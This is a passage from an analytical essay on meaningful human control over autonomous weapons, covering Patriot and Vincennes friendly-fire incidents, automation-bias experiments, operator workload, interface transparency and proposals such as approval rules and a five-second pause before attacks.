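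However, the comparison may make control directives for weapons seem more acceptable than they are. A care directive guides relatives and doctors, who can see the patient and ask what the patient would have wanted in a situation the document doesn't mention. Nobody can interpret a control directive in this way for a drone that is out of contact. Patients also accept risks mainly for themselves, while a control directive imposes risks on civilians who had no part in writing it.

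Armies already control people in advance, which seems to support Devitt's case. A commander who sends a patrol beyond radio range, for example, still has some control over it. Madison, McDowell and colleagues (2025), most of them US Army researchers, describe briefings in which subordinates restate the mission and the commander's intent, then explain in detail how they will carry out the mission. Together with rules of engagement, these briefings give commanders what the researchers call acceptable, though not absolute, control.

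But these briefings work partly because subordinates can use the commander's intent to improvise when the plan fails. Devitt cites the Battle of Goose Green in the Falklands War, where a detailed, phased plan nearly led to disaster for the British. She accepts that directives for machines would have to specify many more options than orders to soldiers do. Omissions matter more when a directive relies more heavily on lists of situations.

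### Tracking reasons and tracing responsibility

In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) argue that a person can be in control without being nearby or acting shortly before the attack. In their philosophical account, a system is under meaningful human control only if it meets two conditions they call tracking and tracing.

Tracking means that the system responds to the relevant human moral reasons and to the facts that matter for them. One can test this by asking whether the system would detect children near the target and hold fire, and whether it would go ahead if there were none. It has to respond correctly across a wide range of circumstances. A network that recognises tanks by the mud around them fails the test even if it makes no mistakes in a particular operation.

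Tracing means that at least one person involved in designing or using the system understands what it can do, what effects it may have, and that others may hold that person responsible for those effects. The idea comes from cases like drunk driving, where a driver may be unable to drive safely at the time of an accident but is responsible because they chose to drink earlier.

On this account, delay does not in itself remove control. If a weapon tracked every reason that matters to its commander, it would remain under control for six hours without anyone watching. Human supervision would be only one way to make the whole system respond to reasons.

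Existing weapons are far from this standard. In 2018, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven judged that robotic systems couldn't follow the reasoning that the law of war requires or adapt to enough morally relevant features of a battlefield. They concluded that a weapon would not be under meaningful human control if it started attacks without supervision in an unstructured environment. Recognition software has improved since then, but a weapon can get better at recognizing tanks without being able to detect whether the crew is trying to surrender.

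A weapon that can't detect surrender has this flaw from the moment it is activated, but a longer delay makes the flaw more likely to matter. Suppose a change that the weapon can't detect, but that would make its commander call off the attack, occurs on average once every 20 hours and then persists. The chance that it has occurred is about 0.8% after ten minutes and 26% after six hours. An effective supervisor could compensate for many of these failures, but without supervision no one can intervene during a long delay, when human judgment is more likely to be needed.

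On this account, a weapon that can't distinguish civilians from soldiers may still be under meaningful human control when a commander knowingly uses it to carry out an unlawful attack, because its behaviour fits the commander's reasons. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept this consequence, though it may seem odd. Control makes it possible to hold the commander responsible, but it does not make the attack lawful or right.

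They also disagree with the legal scholar Mark Roorda, who argues that following NATO's targeting procedures before launch keeps an autonomous weapon under sufficient control. They accept that the decisive human choice can come well before the attack, but doubt that following a procedure ensures that the commander understands the weapon. A commander would have to judge its accuracy, its software's resistance to tampering, its need for supervision and the training of its operators, among other things. Programmers might know the weapon's limits but assume that commanders are responsible for its use, while commanders accept that responsibility but overestimate what the weapon can do. No single person would then meet both parts of the tracing condition.

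A long delay can create the same gap within one headquarters. Suppose a commander who has studied the drone's limits activates it at six in the morning and hands over to a colleague at noon. The colleague knows that a drone is patrolling the road but not that its software is unreliable in rain. At two o'clock it starts to rain. The colleague has a working link and plenty of time to withdraw the drone, but doesn't know there is a reason to. A written directive could prevent this if it listed rain among the drone's weaknesses and required a briefing at every handover.

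## Why operators fail to intervene

The colleague who took over at noon lacked one fact about the drone, but operators can let a wrong attack go ahead even when they have all the facts they need, a working link and enough time. Much of the reason is the task itself.

In 2003, American crews operating the Patriot air-defence missile system shot down two friendly aircraft. Major General Michael Vane, the commanding general at Fort Bliss, later asked how to get a crew to be vigilant at the right moment. He described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who has worked with the Patriot for more than 35 years, recounts the exchange in *Patriot Wars* (2017).

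The interface problem is that an operator must watch for hours while nothing happens, then understand the situation and act within seconds, using information the machine has selected. If a drone gives its operator one 20-second alert in an eight-hour shift, the operator's attention matters for 0.07% of the shift, and nobody knows beforehand when the alert will come.

In *Human–Machine Interfaces in Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a report for UNIDIR, Puscas (2022) points out that an operator far from the machine perceives its surroundings only through the interface, the hardware and software used to monitor and control it. A sentry who doubts a radar picture can look out of the window, but the operator of a drone 100 miles away usually has to check the software's judgement against pictures from the same drone.

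Operators also learn to trust the weapon because it is usually right. On the tank road, it attacked 0.4 tanks and, by mistake, 0.02 construction vehicles an hour. If the army replaced it after every attack, an operator would see 20 correct attacks and one mistaken one in about 50 hours, or six shifts. An operator who approved every attack without looking would be right 20 times out of 21. A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera found that people made significantly more errors of over-reliance with automation that was always highly accurate than with automation whose accuracy varied.

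### Four kinds of failure

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) describes two forms of it. In an error of commission, the operator acts on wrong advice, for example by confirming an attack on a bulldozer that the software has labelled a tank. In an error of omission, the operator does nothing because the machine gave no alert, even when a bus is plainly visible on the screen.

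Loss of vigilance is a decline in a person's ability to notice rare events during a long watch. Even an operator with no particular trust in the software may fail to notice a bus.

An operator can also lose situational awareness through inactivity. The operator may notice an alert at once but not have followed the traffic for the past two hours because the software was doing so. Hawley writes that people in this position are slower to detect that something is abnormal and take longer to regain control. He reads Vane's "one minute of panic" as describing a crew scrambling to work out what was going on.

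Mode confusion is a mistake about what the machine is set to do. For example, an operator understands the situation on the road but believes that the drone needs approval to attack, when it is set to attack unless someone objects.

These failures can look identical afterwards because in each case nobody pressed the stop button. Distinguishing them matters because a measure that helps with one may do nothing for another. A louder alarm may rouse an inattentive operator, but it won't make an operator who trusts the label on the screen doubt it. An operator who is mistaken about the mode may hear the alarm and still wait for a request that the system won't make.

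### Mackworth's clock

The classic evidence on vigilance comes from Norman Mackworth, a British psychologist who wanted to know why radar operators on long patrols missed the faint echoes of submarines. In *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search* (1948), he had people spend two hours watching a pointer move around a blank clock face in small, regular steps. Twelve times in each half-hour, at irregular intervals, the pointer jumped twice the usual distance, and they had to press a key.

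People missed about 15% of the double jumps in the first half-hour and more than a quarter in each later half-hour, so most of the decline came early. Performance didn't decline when watchers alternated half an hour at the clock with half an hour of rest.

Mackworth's task was easier than supervising a weapon in one respect, because his signals came 24 times an hour, whereas the operator on the tank road sees a mistaken attack every 50 hours. Later experiments generally found that people miss more signals when signals are rarer. But Mackworth's pointer made no sound, while a weapon can sound an alarm, so his result applies best to things the machine does not report, such as a bus that the software has ignored.

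### A Tornado that looked like a missile

On the night of 22 March 2003, a British Tornado jet was returning to its base in Kuwait from a mission over Iraq when it appeared on the radar of a Patriot battery watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British inquiry into what followed.

The Patriot's computer classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. The computer's criteria were very broad because they covered the many such missiles available worldwide, and the aircraft met them when it began its descent. The crew's screen showed the symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming directly at them. They queried the object with Identification Friend or Foe (IFF), a radio system to which friendly aircraft reply automatically, and got no answer. They had about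 one minute to decide, and they fired, killing both airmen.

The crew checked the computer's classification by looking for an IFF reply, but this check was not independent, because the computer had classified the object partly by the absence of a reply. The inquiry concluded that the Tornado's IFF had a fault the aircrew didn't know about, most likely a power failure that triggered no cockpit warning. The same fault therefore contributed to both the computer's error and the crew's failure to catch it.

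The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew depended on a radio relay through a neighbouring battery and lacked the wider picture of the airspace. The inquiry thought a wider picture would probably have helped them identify the Tornado as friendly. The crew also hadn't loaded the codes for a second, unencrypted IFF mode that all coalition aircraft used.

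A minute may have been long enough to stop this engagement. According to the inquiry, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado if the crew had delayed firing, because the aircraft's flight path was changing. But training had taught the crew to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and they had practised recognising generic threats rather than false alarms. They also believed that a missile was heading for them, so waiting would have seemed to risk their lives.

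American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US Central Command found no negligence by the operators who shot down the jet and blamed the misidentification on its failed transponder. The British inquiry listed the transponder as one of eight contributory factors, along with the classification criteria, the training and the rules of engagement. The British explanation is more convincing, because transponders fail from time to time and a system that counts a missing signal as evidence that an aircraft is hostile needs a safeguard against such failures.

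### An order that meant "fire"

After the Tornado's loss, commanders wanted a second check before a Patriot could fire. According to Hawley, batteries therefore put their launchers on standby but left the system in automatic mode, in which it fires unless a person stops it. The computer could still initiate an engagement, but no missile would launch until someone returned a launcher to ready.

In April the system showed a false ballistic missile track, which investigators later traced to electromagnetic interference. The tactical director at the battalion's command post ordered the batteries to bring their launchers to ready, intending only that they prepare to fire. Because the batteries were in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired. The interceptor switched on its seeker as it approached the predicted position, detected a US Navy F/A-18 there, and hit it, killing the pilot.

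This is a clear case of mode confusion, though Hawley doesn't use the term. He thinks the tactical director either did not know which mode the batteries were in or forgot it in the heat of the moment. The precaution gave people a real veto, but it also contributed to the error by turning a routine order to prepare into an order to shoot.

The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reports that Central Command found operators at two batteries and a command centre had all mistaken the aircraft for an Iraqi missile. Their agreement was weak evidence that the identification was correct if all three sites relied on the same kind of radar and software.

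The operators had one more chance to intervene, because a Patriot operator can abort a missile in flight. An Army board recommended a reprimand for the tactical director, arguing that there had been enough evidence to abort. Hawley calls this hindsight bias. The crews had done what their training and their superiors encouraged, and he doubts that they ever knew they were shooting at an F/A-18.

### Two errors in 41,000 flights

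The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, considered Patriot's missile defence in the war a substantial success. Patriots engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended, almost certainly stopping every one. Coalition aircraft meanwhile flew about 41,000 sorties, more than 4,000 for each of those missiles.

Hawley counts 11 engagements, two of which hit friendly aircraft, so nearly one firing in five was a mistake. Across all 41,000 sorties, the same two mistakes come to one in 20,500. This rate is much lower because real targets were rare. An operator who judges the system by its daily behaviour sees the lower rate, which looks excellent, but the decision to stop an engagement depends on something closer to the higher one.

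The board identified three shortfalls. The encrypted IFF mode performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises. Air-defence systems did not share data well, so a battery could be "very much alone". Patriot's largely automatic way of operating suited heavy missile attacks rather than skies with many friendly aircraft. The board recommended giving operators more oversight and control, which would require new software, displays and training.

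Hawley agrees about the causes but is less hopeful about the operators. Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, an earlier system built to fight a nuclear missile attack at the edge of space, where almost anything approaching would be hostile. The mode gave operators few chances to influence an engagement. After the 1991 Gulf War, the Army concluded that the mode worked, relied on it more and reduced its crews' training and experience. According to an Army briefing covered in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), officers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years, and some of the skills they needed for situational awareness had atrophied.

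Hawley warned of these problems in an unpublished 1992 paper. A member of the Army's investigating team later told him that the paper had predicted everything that happened to Patriot in the 2003 war. Hawley concludes that an automated system with an inadequately trained crew is in effect fully automated, whatever its official category. He adds that he is no longer sure what training would be adequate, because people are very poor at staying vigilant and maintaining the awareness that supervision requires.

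Hawley disagrees with the board. More control should help if crews failed because the system gave them too little of it, but additional controls will often go unused if people can't supervise well for long periods even under good conditions. The F/A-18 incident gives Hawley some support, since commanders had just added a control and the crew misunderstood it.

Hawley argues that in a large missile attack, operators who trust the system too little could be overwhelmed and prevent it from doing its job, so he does not conclude that people should approve every shot.

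### When the machine was right

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The ship was exchanging fire with Iranian gunboats when the airliner took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that military aircraft also used. The captain fired about seven minutes after take-off.

Kahn and colleagues write that the ship's Aegis combat system correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner and that the crew rejected this output under extreme stress. "Rejected" may be too strong, because some of the crew seem to have misread or forgotten the data rather than considered it and decided that the machine was wrong. According to the US Navy's investigation, the system's recordings showed an aircraft climbing steadily and sending a civilian transponder code, but members of the crew reported that it was descending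 towards the ship and had sent a code associated with Iranian F-14 fighters. The investigators attributed these mistaken reports largely to stress and to the crew's expectation of an attack.

The display made it hard to tell whether the aircraft was climbing. The large screens in front of the captain showed where the aircraft was but not its height, which operators had to read as a number on a small screen. During a gun battle, somebody had to remember the previous number and compare it with the new one.

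The Vincennes crew failed to take in correct measurements, whereas the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado believed a wrong classification. Teaching operators to doubt the machine might have saved the Tornado but not the airliner, and teaching them to trust it might have done the opposite. More accurate sensors would not have saved the airliner, because the measurements were already accurate.

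The Vincennes incident shows how far a supervisor's understanding of a situation can differ from the data in the system, even when the supervisor is highly trained and fully alert. The ship was not operating a weapon that selected its own target, so the incident is not evidence of whether a person would have stopped an autonomous attack.

In December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired two missiles at American F/A-18s returning to the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. One destroyed its target after the crew ejected, and the other narrowly missed. Hope Hodge Seck's *Five minutes of chaos* (Air Force Times, 2025) describes the Navy's investigation. The identification friend or foe (IFF) system and the data link between ships and aircraft had been failing for weeks, but people on the Gettysburg believed both were working. They also thought all friendly aircraft had already landed,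 and their system showed the two jets as "unknown".

Someone told the ship over the radio to stop shooting, but for almost five minutes after the first report of the engagement, the battle watch captain gave no order to cease fire or break off. The investigation found that the ship's commanding officer had low situational awareness and that his team was unable to help him regain it. Although people had chosen to fire and another person warned them that they were wrong, they still took minutes to revise their understanding of the situation. That is far longer than the intervention window of most weapons discussed so far.

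### Taking advice from an algorithm

Accidents show how supervision can fail but not how often, because nobody investigates the shifts on which an operator stops a mistake. Experiments can measure error rates, though under artificial conditions.

The largest experiment on military use of AI advice, *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023; journal version 2024), surveyed about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Participants used features such as the shape of the wings and tail to judge whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or an enemy. After five practice rounds, each person identified ten aircraft, with 7 or 10 seconds for each and parts of the picture obscured.

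In most rounds, the participant then received advice and could change their answer. The advice came from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and the survey described this source as either extensively tested and trained or still in testing. Whether the advice was right was random.

People changed their answers 23% of the time. When they had AI advice, the estimated chance of a change was 20% for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25% for those with a moderate amount, and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this to mean that people with no background in AI distrust the algorithm, people with some background trust it too much because a little knowledge makes them overconfident, and experts know when to question it.

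This interpretation is plausible, but the main measure does not establish it. The measure counts a switch to correct advice the same as a switch to wrong advice, even though a person who switches to correct advice has used the algorithm well. The participants also did little better than chance in practice, averaging 2.65 correct answers in five rounds when guessing would have averaged 2.5. Someone who can hardly tell the aircraft apart has good reason to accept advice from an algorithm that has supposedly passed extensive tests.

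Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. In the five easier rounds, where participants could verify the answer from the picture, the cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9% of trials and the civilians in 9.0%.

Those percentages understate how persuasive wrong advice was, because they appear to include trials in which the advice was right. The researchers estimate that, in trials with wrong advice and after adjusting for other differences, cadets followed it about 8% of the time and civilians about 18%, so cadets were still less than half as likely to follow it.

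Cadets and civilians rejected correct AI advice at nearly the same rate, in 44.4% and 45.1% of trials. The researchers conclude that reducing over-reliance on AI does not automatically reduce distrust of it. However, these rates may overstate distrust. The study analysed 1,592 trials, close to the 1,560 expected if it counted every easy round with AI advice (702 people × 5 rounds × 4 of the 9 conditions). If so, many of the people who "rejected" correct advice had probably given the right answer already and had nothing to change. The researchers note that the measure can't separate distrust from confidence in one's own answer.

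The cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often when told that the adviser had been extensively tested as when told that it was still being tested. Kahn and colleagues see this as a sign of well-calibrated trust. Trusting a tested system more would often be sensible in real life, but in the experiment the label carried no information, because both kinds of adviser were equally likely to be wrong. The Patriot crews had also been assured that their system was reliable.

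### How many weapons one person can watch

An operator who supervises several weapons has less time for each. Researchers who study teams of people and robots call the number that one person can handle the "fan-out", and estimate it as:

fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1

Neglect time is how long a machine can work acceptably without attention. Interaction time is how long the operator needs to deal with it when it needs attention. If a drone can search for five minutes on its own and then needs one minute of the operator's time, the fan-out is 5/1 + 1 = 6. While the operator spends a minute on one drone, the other five can search on their own, and the operator returns to the first drone six minutes after starting on it.

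The formula works only if the drones need attention one at a time. In reality, two may need it at once, and one has to wait. Suppose requests come at random, still after five minutes on average, and each takes a random time averaging one minute. Queueing theory then gives the following results.

| Drones per operator | Share of time the operator is busy | Average wait for attention | Chance that the operator is busy when a drone needs attention |
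|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 32% | 10 seconds | 17% |
| 4 | 60% | 39 seconds | 47% |
| 6 | 81% | 85 seconds | 72% |

Mary Cummings, an engineer and former US Navy fighter pilot, and her colleagues adjust the fan-out by adding waiting time to interaction time. With six drones, the average wait is about 1.4 minutes and the formula gives 5/(1 + 1.4) + 1, or about 3, so six drones are too many. With four drones, the wait is about 0.65 minutes and the formula gives 5/(1 + 0.65) + 1, or about 4, which matches the number of drones assumed.

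In *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (2008), Cummings and Mitchell counted the time a drone waits because its operator has not noticed that it needs help, as well as the time it spends in a queue for the operator's attention. In their simulation, including all the delays cut the number of drones one operator was predicted to handle by up to 67%, and loss of situational awareness caused most of the delay.

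In an experiment Cummings and Guerlain published in 2007, 42 US Navy personnel each supervised 8, 12 or 16 simulated missiles in flight, redirecting them to urgent new targets while handling other tasks. The missiles otherwise flew themselves. With 16 missiles, performance and situational awareness were significantly worse. The researchers suggested that performance starts to fall when operators are busy more than about 70% of the time. In the drone example, four drones keep the operator busy 60% of the time and a fifth would raise this to 72%, so this rule also gives a limit of four.

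Even four drones may be too many if the operator's job is to veto attacks. Fan-out treats a short delay as a loss of efficiency, which is reasonable for a drone that needs a new route. But if a drone is about to attack and the operator has 20 seconds to intervene, the operator must not be busy with another drone. That would be the case nearly half the time with four drones and one time in six with two. The fact that Navy operators managed 12 missiles fairly well therefore doesn't show how many searching weapons one person could stop in time.

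Requests for attention are also unlikely to be independent, although the table assumes they are. If several drones are searching the same road when a convoy arrives, all of them may alert the operator within the same minute.

### From the laboratory to a trained crew

Much of this evidence comes from people unlike military crews. Mackworth's watchers had nothing at stake, and most participants in the aircraft surveys were civilians who had learned the task a few minutes earlier. Real crews have long training, colleagues beside them and a strong reason to care about the result, so one might expect them to do much better.

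The West Point results partly support that expectation, since cadets followed wrong advice less often than civilians did. The difference is more impressive in one way because only two answers were possible, so only people who started with the right one could be misled into switching. Cadets were probably in that position more often, having scored 77% in the practice rounds against the civilians' 52%. They may have resisted wrong advice because of their military education, because they knew more about AI, or because they took more care over a survey that earned them course credit. The civilians had also answered three years earlier, which may account for some of the difference.

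The survey also tests very little of the interface problem. It took a median of 12 minutes, too short for participants to become bored, and every piece of advice prompted them to think again. The researchers acknowledge that it could detect errors of commission but not errors of omission. A cadet who can reject a wrong label during a short survey may still miss a wrong attack several hours into a night shift.

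Real crews also face pressures that laboratory studies leave out, and some of these make operators less likely to intervene. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado was fully trained and thought a missile was coming at them. After 2003, the Army added incidents like those in the war to its training and taught operators how to question the system's classifications. Hawley wrote in 2017 that the same kinds of incident still occurred in operational tests, particularly when unscripted events put crews in situations they had not practised.

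Hawley thinks human-factors research is very good at predicting what kinds of error operators will make, but very weak at predicting when or how often. The evidence here fits that view. Operators of a weapon that waits for hours will probably sometimes trust a wrong label, miss a silent change, respond slowly to an alert or mistake the mode. But no one can use the 8% from West Point or the 25% from Mackworth's clock as the chance that a trained operator will fail to stop a mistaken attack. Measuring that chance would require real crews to watch real displays through full shifts, with mistaken engagements as rare as they are in service. If one occurred every 50 hours, observing even 30 would take 1,500 hours.

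## Interfaces that could preserve control

Without such a study, the case for any particular interface rests on short experiments, many of them with students, and on expert judgement. Puscas, whose UNIDIR study draws on research literature and interviews with specialists, says an interface should help the operator observe what the weapon is doing, predict what it will do next and influence it. The American directive requires interfaces that trained operators can readily understand, but Puscas warns against treating this as a demand for simplicity. Many experts think a simple screen merely hides the system's complexity.

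### Showing aims, reasons and forecasts

Designers can show the operator more of what the machine is doing and why, an approach researchers call automation transparency. Many designs follow Chen and colleagues' Situation Awareness-based Agent Transparency model. At the model's first level, the display shows the machine's goal and proposed action. The second level adds the reasoning, and the third adds the expected outcome and its uncertainty.

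On the tank road, a first-level alert might mark a vehicle as the drone's next target. The second level would add that the vehicle's outline and engine heat match the target profile. The third would add that the drone will probably hit the vehicle in 25 seconds, 60 metres from a bus stop. These alerts could help an operator who has lost track of the situation. They could also prevent mode confusion if the display shows that the drone will attack unless someone stops it.

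Mercado and colleagues tested the model in *Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management* (2016). Participants directed a mixed group of unmanned vehicles while software recommended a first and second choice of plan for each mission. Each participant completed eight missions at each of three levels of transparency, and the software was wrong in three of every eight. Performance improved with transparency, and response time and workload did not increase.

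The results of a later experiment on how people handle wrong advice were less encouraging. In Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft (2024), *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, 131 students each judged 200 recommendations about which of two unmanned vehicles to send on a mission. The software was right 75% of the time. In half the missions, a fuller display showed how the software had scored each vehicle and which conditions, such as rain, it had taken into account.

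With the fuller display, students accepted correct advice 91% of the time, up from about 86% with the basic one. They rejected wrong advice about equally often with both displays, 73% of the time with the fuller one and 72% with the basic one. These rates imply that they made the right choice in about 86.5% of missions with the fuller display and 82.5% with the basic one, compared with about 83% in practice rounds without any advice.

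Most of the benefit therefore came from following good advice, but a supervisor must reject bad advice to stop a mistaken attack. The software in this experiment was also wrong far more often than the weapon on the tank road, which is wrong in one attack out of 21. Tatasciore and colleagues describe a related experiment by Gegoff and colleagues, *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*. More transparency helped people reject wrong advice when the software was less reliable, but not when it was highly reliable, perhaps because people no longer examined the explanation closely.

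Van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir (2022), in *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, reviewed 17 experiments and found a generally favourable trend for agent transparency, usually without extra workload. In twelve of the experiments, the participants were not experts in the task. The results were more promising when people responded to proposals or supervised a machine and could intervene than when they only monitored it.

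The review includes Skraaning and Jamieson's *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle*, an unusually realistic set of studies in which licensed crews operated a simulated nuclear power plant. Crews responded faster to faults when displays showed what the automation of individual components was doing. When automation ran the whole plant, extra displays of its activities brought no clear benefit, and crews noticed fewer deviations in the plant. This last arrangement most resembles supervising a weapon that searches by itself. The crews may have been watching the automation instead of the plant, and a weapon operator might similarly study the drone's reasoning and fail to notice a civilian bus.

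Explanations also have drawbacks. Puscas notes that they can lead operators to trust a system they should be checking, and that they take time to read. She adds that perfect transparency could shift all the blame for an error to the operator, who would supposedly have had everything needed to prevent it.

### Showing how sure the machine is

A confidence label might help operators decide when to check a system's advice. In the 2024 experiment, about half the students saw the software's advice labeled "highly" or "somewhat" confident. By design, highly confident advice was right 90% of the time and somewhat confident advice 60%.

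The confidence labels brought no overall benefit. Students rejected 74% of wrong advice when the software's confidence was lower, but only 64% when it was high. A weapon's software may well give less accurate labels in an unfamiliar scene.

Other evidence is mixed. Tatasciore and colleagues recount that pilots who saw a system's confidence in its advice about aircraft icing were less prone to automation bias than pilots who knew only its overall reliability. But a common strategy among those who saw it was to reject all low-confidence advice, including correct advice. In two studies reported in *Effects Of Agent Transparency On Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness* (2017), transparency increased operators' trust, but adding information about uncertainty did not increase it further. The aim is for trust to match the machine's reliability, so the lack of a further increase need not be a failure.

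### Approval or veto

Designers also have to choose what happens if the operator does nothing. With a veto, the attack goes ahead unless the operator objects in time. If the weapon needs approval, it does not attack until the operator says yes.

Suppose weapons on the tank road propose 1,000 correct attacks and 50 mistaken ones. The operators miss one alert in five. When they see an alert, they catch three-quarters of the mistakes and let every correct attack proceed.

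| Rule | Mistaken attacks carried out | Correct attacks carried out |
|---|---|---|
| Attack unless the operator objects | 20 | 1,000 |
| Attack only if the operator approves | 10 | 800 |

Requiring approval halves the number of mistaken attacks but also prevents 200 correct ones. All of the improvement comes from alerts that the operators missed. If they approved everything they saw, 40 of the 50 mistaken attacks would still go ahead. Requiring approval therefore works well against inattention but does little to counter automation bias.

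Requiring an operator's final approval also makes a drone resemble the roadside drones that operators wake for an attack, so the engagement is no longer deferred. The commander keeps control by giving up the delegation that made the weapon attractive where links are unreliable. If the weapon instead attacks unless the operator vetoes it, it will treat a broken link as consent unless designers make it check the connection first.

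Experts often prefer to require human approval when civilians are at risk. *Table-Top Exercises on the Human Element and Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Persi Paoli, Spazian and Anand, 2021) reports on six exercises that UNIDIR held with 198 experts from 75 countries. The experts chose among direct control, approval, veto and no supervision for each step of an attack in four land-warfare scenarios.

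The experts were most willing to accept autonomy in finding and tracking targets. For the final checks before an attack, when the risk to civilians was high, legal experts leaned towards direct control, while technical and military experts also considered approval a valid option. The experts generally wanted the strictest control over the attack itself, except when the target was in a known location and there was little or no risk to civilians. In that case, opinions were spread almost evenly across all four options. A weapon searching for targets near a village would not meet those conditions.

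Legal experts thought a veto could be acceptable in some circumstances, but they assumed that operators could communicate with the weapon at all times. Some military experts saw a weapon's ability to work without a link as an important advantage, while others worried that an operator would lose awareness and the ability to intervene. UNIDIR collected these preferences to stimulate discussion, so they are not statistical evidence, and they do not show whether approval or a veto works better in practice.

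### The case for five seconds

Americans for Responsible Innovation proposes requiring at least five seconds between a machine's recommendation to use lethal force and the attack. The minimum would apply by default to non-time-critical attacks on people, vehicles, ships and aircraft. Systems that shoot down incoming rockets and missiles would be exempt, and commanders could waive the rule when operations required it.

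The lower end of the estimate comes from research on drivers who take back control from an automated car. With less than about three seconds, they can't build even minimal awareness of the situation, and their understanding keeps improving up to about seven seconds. The upper end comes from research on combat identification, which became significantly worse when position updates arrived about ten seconds late. Five seconds lies between these limits.

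The driving research supports the claim that one or two seconds is too short. It gives less support to the claim that five is enough, because a driver looks directly at the road, while a drone operator must interpret pictures and symbols of a distant place. In the 2024 vehicle experiment, students took about 11 seconds on average to reach a correct decision, even though they were already at the screen and expecting the next task. Their task required more calculation than recognising a tank, so the comparison is rough.

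The identification research provides little basis for setting an upper limit on the pause before an attack. It shows the harm from late position updates, which give the operator old information, but an operator who waits five seconds before an attack can watch a live picture throughout.

Americans for Responsible Innovation also cites the Tornado incident and puts the time from detection to impact at under ten seconds. The British inquiry said the crew had about one minute to decide. If the inquiry is right, the incident suggests that even much more than five seconds can be too little time for a crew with poor information and the wrong training.

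The proposal is more convincing as a minimum than as a sufficient safeguard, and Americans for Responsible Innovation presents it as a minimum. It would bar operators from approving a strike after only glancing at a score. It would be a small burden when a drone can circle once more, but an enemy without such a rule could gain an advantage in a fast exchange of fire.

The law would have to specify when the five seconds start and end. In the earlier example, a command took 2 seconds to reach the drone, which needed 3 more to turn away. If the five-second pause started when the drone recommended a strike and ended when it passed the point of no return, the operator would have no time to think. To be useful, the period should start when the alert reaches the operator and end at the last moment a stop command would still work.

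None of this helps with a weapon that is out of contact. It could pause for five seconds or five minutes before each strike, but nobody would receive its recommendation. A pedestrian might walk clear or into danger during the pause, but the delay would add no human judgment.

### Warnings that conditions have changed

Besides alerting the operator to a target before an attack, an interface could warn that the assumptions the commander made at activation no longer hold. This warning might come hours before any target appears, which would help restore situational awareness and give people time to withdraw the weapon.

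Puscas describes a design approach in which the system prompts the operator when it needs input or lacks information. This works only if the software can detect that it lacks information. Simpler instruments can avoid part of this problem. A clock and a light sensor can show that the weapon is outside the conditions it was tested in, even if the recognition software detects nothing unusual.

The weapon could also help by counting traffic and sending a warning if eight or more heavy vehicles pass along the tank road in a clock hour. The average is about 2.5 an hour (0.5 tanks and two construction vehicles). If vehicles arrive independently, eight or more would pass by chance in about 0.4% of hours, or roughly once in ten days of continuous watching. If a new building site brought ten times as many construction vehicles, a change the commander could not detect from the weapon's silence, the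 warning would almost certainly come within the first full hour.

The same alarm would be nearly useless if most of the tanks left. If tank traffic fell by 90%, the total would drop only from 2.5 heavy vehicles an hour to 2.05, a difference that could take days to notice. A column of ten tanks would also set off the alarm, warning the operator of unusual traffic just as the intended target arrived.

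A system that warns more often catches more changes but produces more false alarms, and operators may start to ignore them. Graded alarms may reduce this problem. Tatasciore and colleagues cite research in which people did better with three alarm levels, such as "ok", "potentially too high" and "too high", than with two.

Designers can also give the operator something useful to do between alerts. Puscas reports that the British defence ministry's doctrine centre suggested that operators search for defined objects and explore anomalies, because active searching keeps people mentally engaged. On the tank road, the operator could count vehicles on the video and compare the result with the weapon's count. This would keep the operator familiar with the traffic and might reveal that the software was missing vehicles, but it would make supervising a second drone harder.

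### Rehearsal in simulation

Operators need to have seen the weapon make mistakes before a better display can help them. Mistaken attacks on the tank road are too rare for crews to learn from, but a simulator could present ten in a morning. Crews could also practise switching modes, handling a lost link and handing over to a colleague. They could rehearse false alarms too, which the Patriot crews had not done before the 2003 war.

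Simulator training could plausibly reduce mode confusion and familiarize operators with the weapon's faults. It is less likely to prevent loss of vigilance, because an operator who expects a mistake every half-hour in the simulator will probably watch more closely than one who sees a mistake once in six shifts in service. Good simulator results may therefore overstate performance in service.

Puscas adds that training crews becomes harder if the software keeps learning, because the software may develop differently in training and in the field. She also warns against training that merely transfers habits from an older interface to a new one. Crews need to know where the weapon is most likely to fail, but one expert she interviewed said engineers tend to highlight where a system works best and find it hard to be open about its weaknesses.

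### A display for the tank road

The hypothetical weapon with an attack rate of 0.42 an hour illustrates how these ideas might fit together. Its commander activated it at 6:00 a.m., relying on a scout's count that ended at 5:30 a.m. It is now 9:00 a.m., and the weapon has not attacked.

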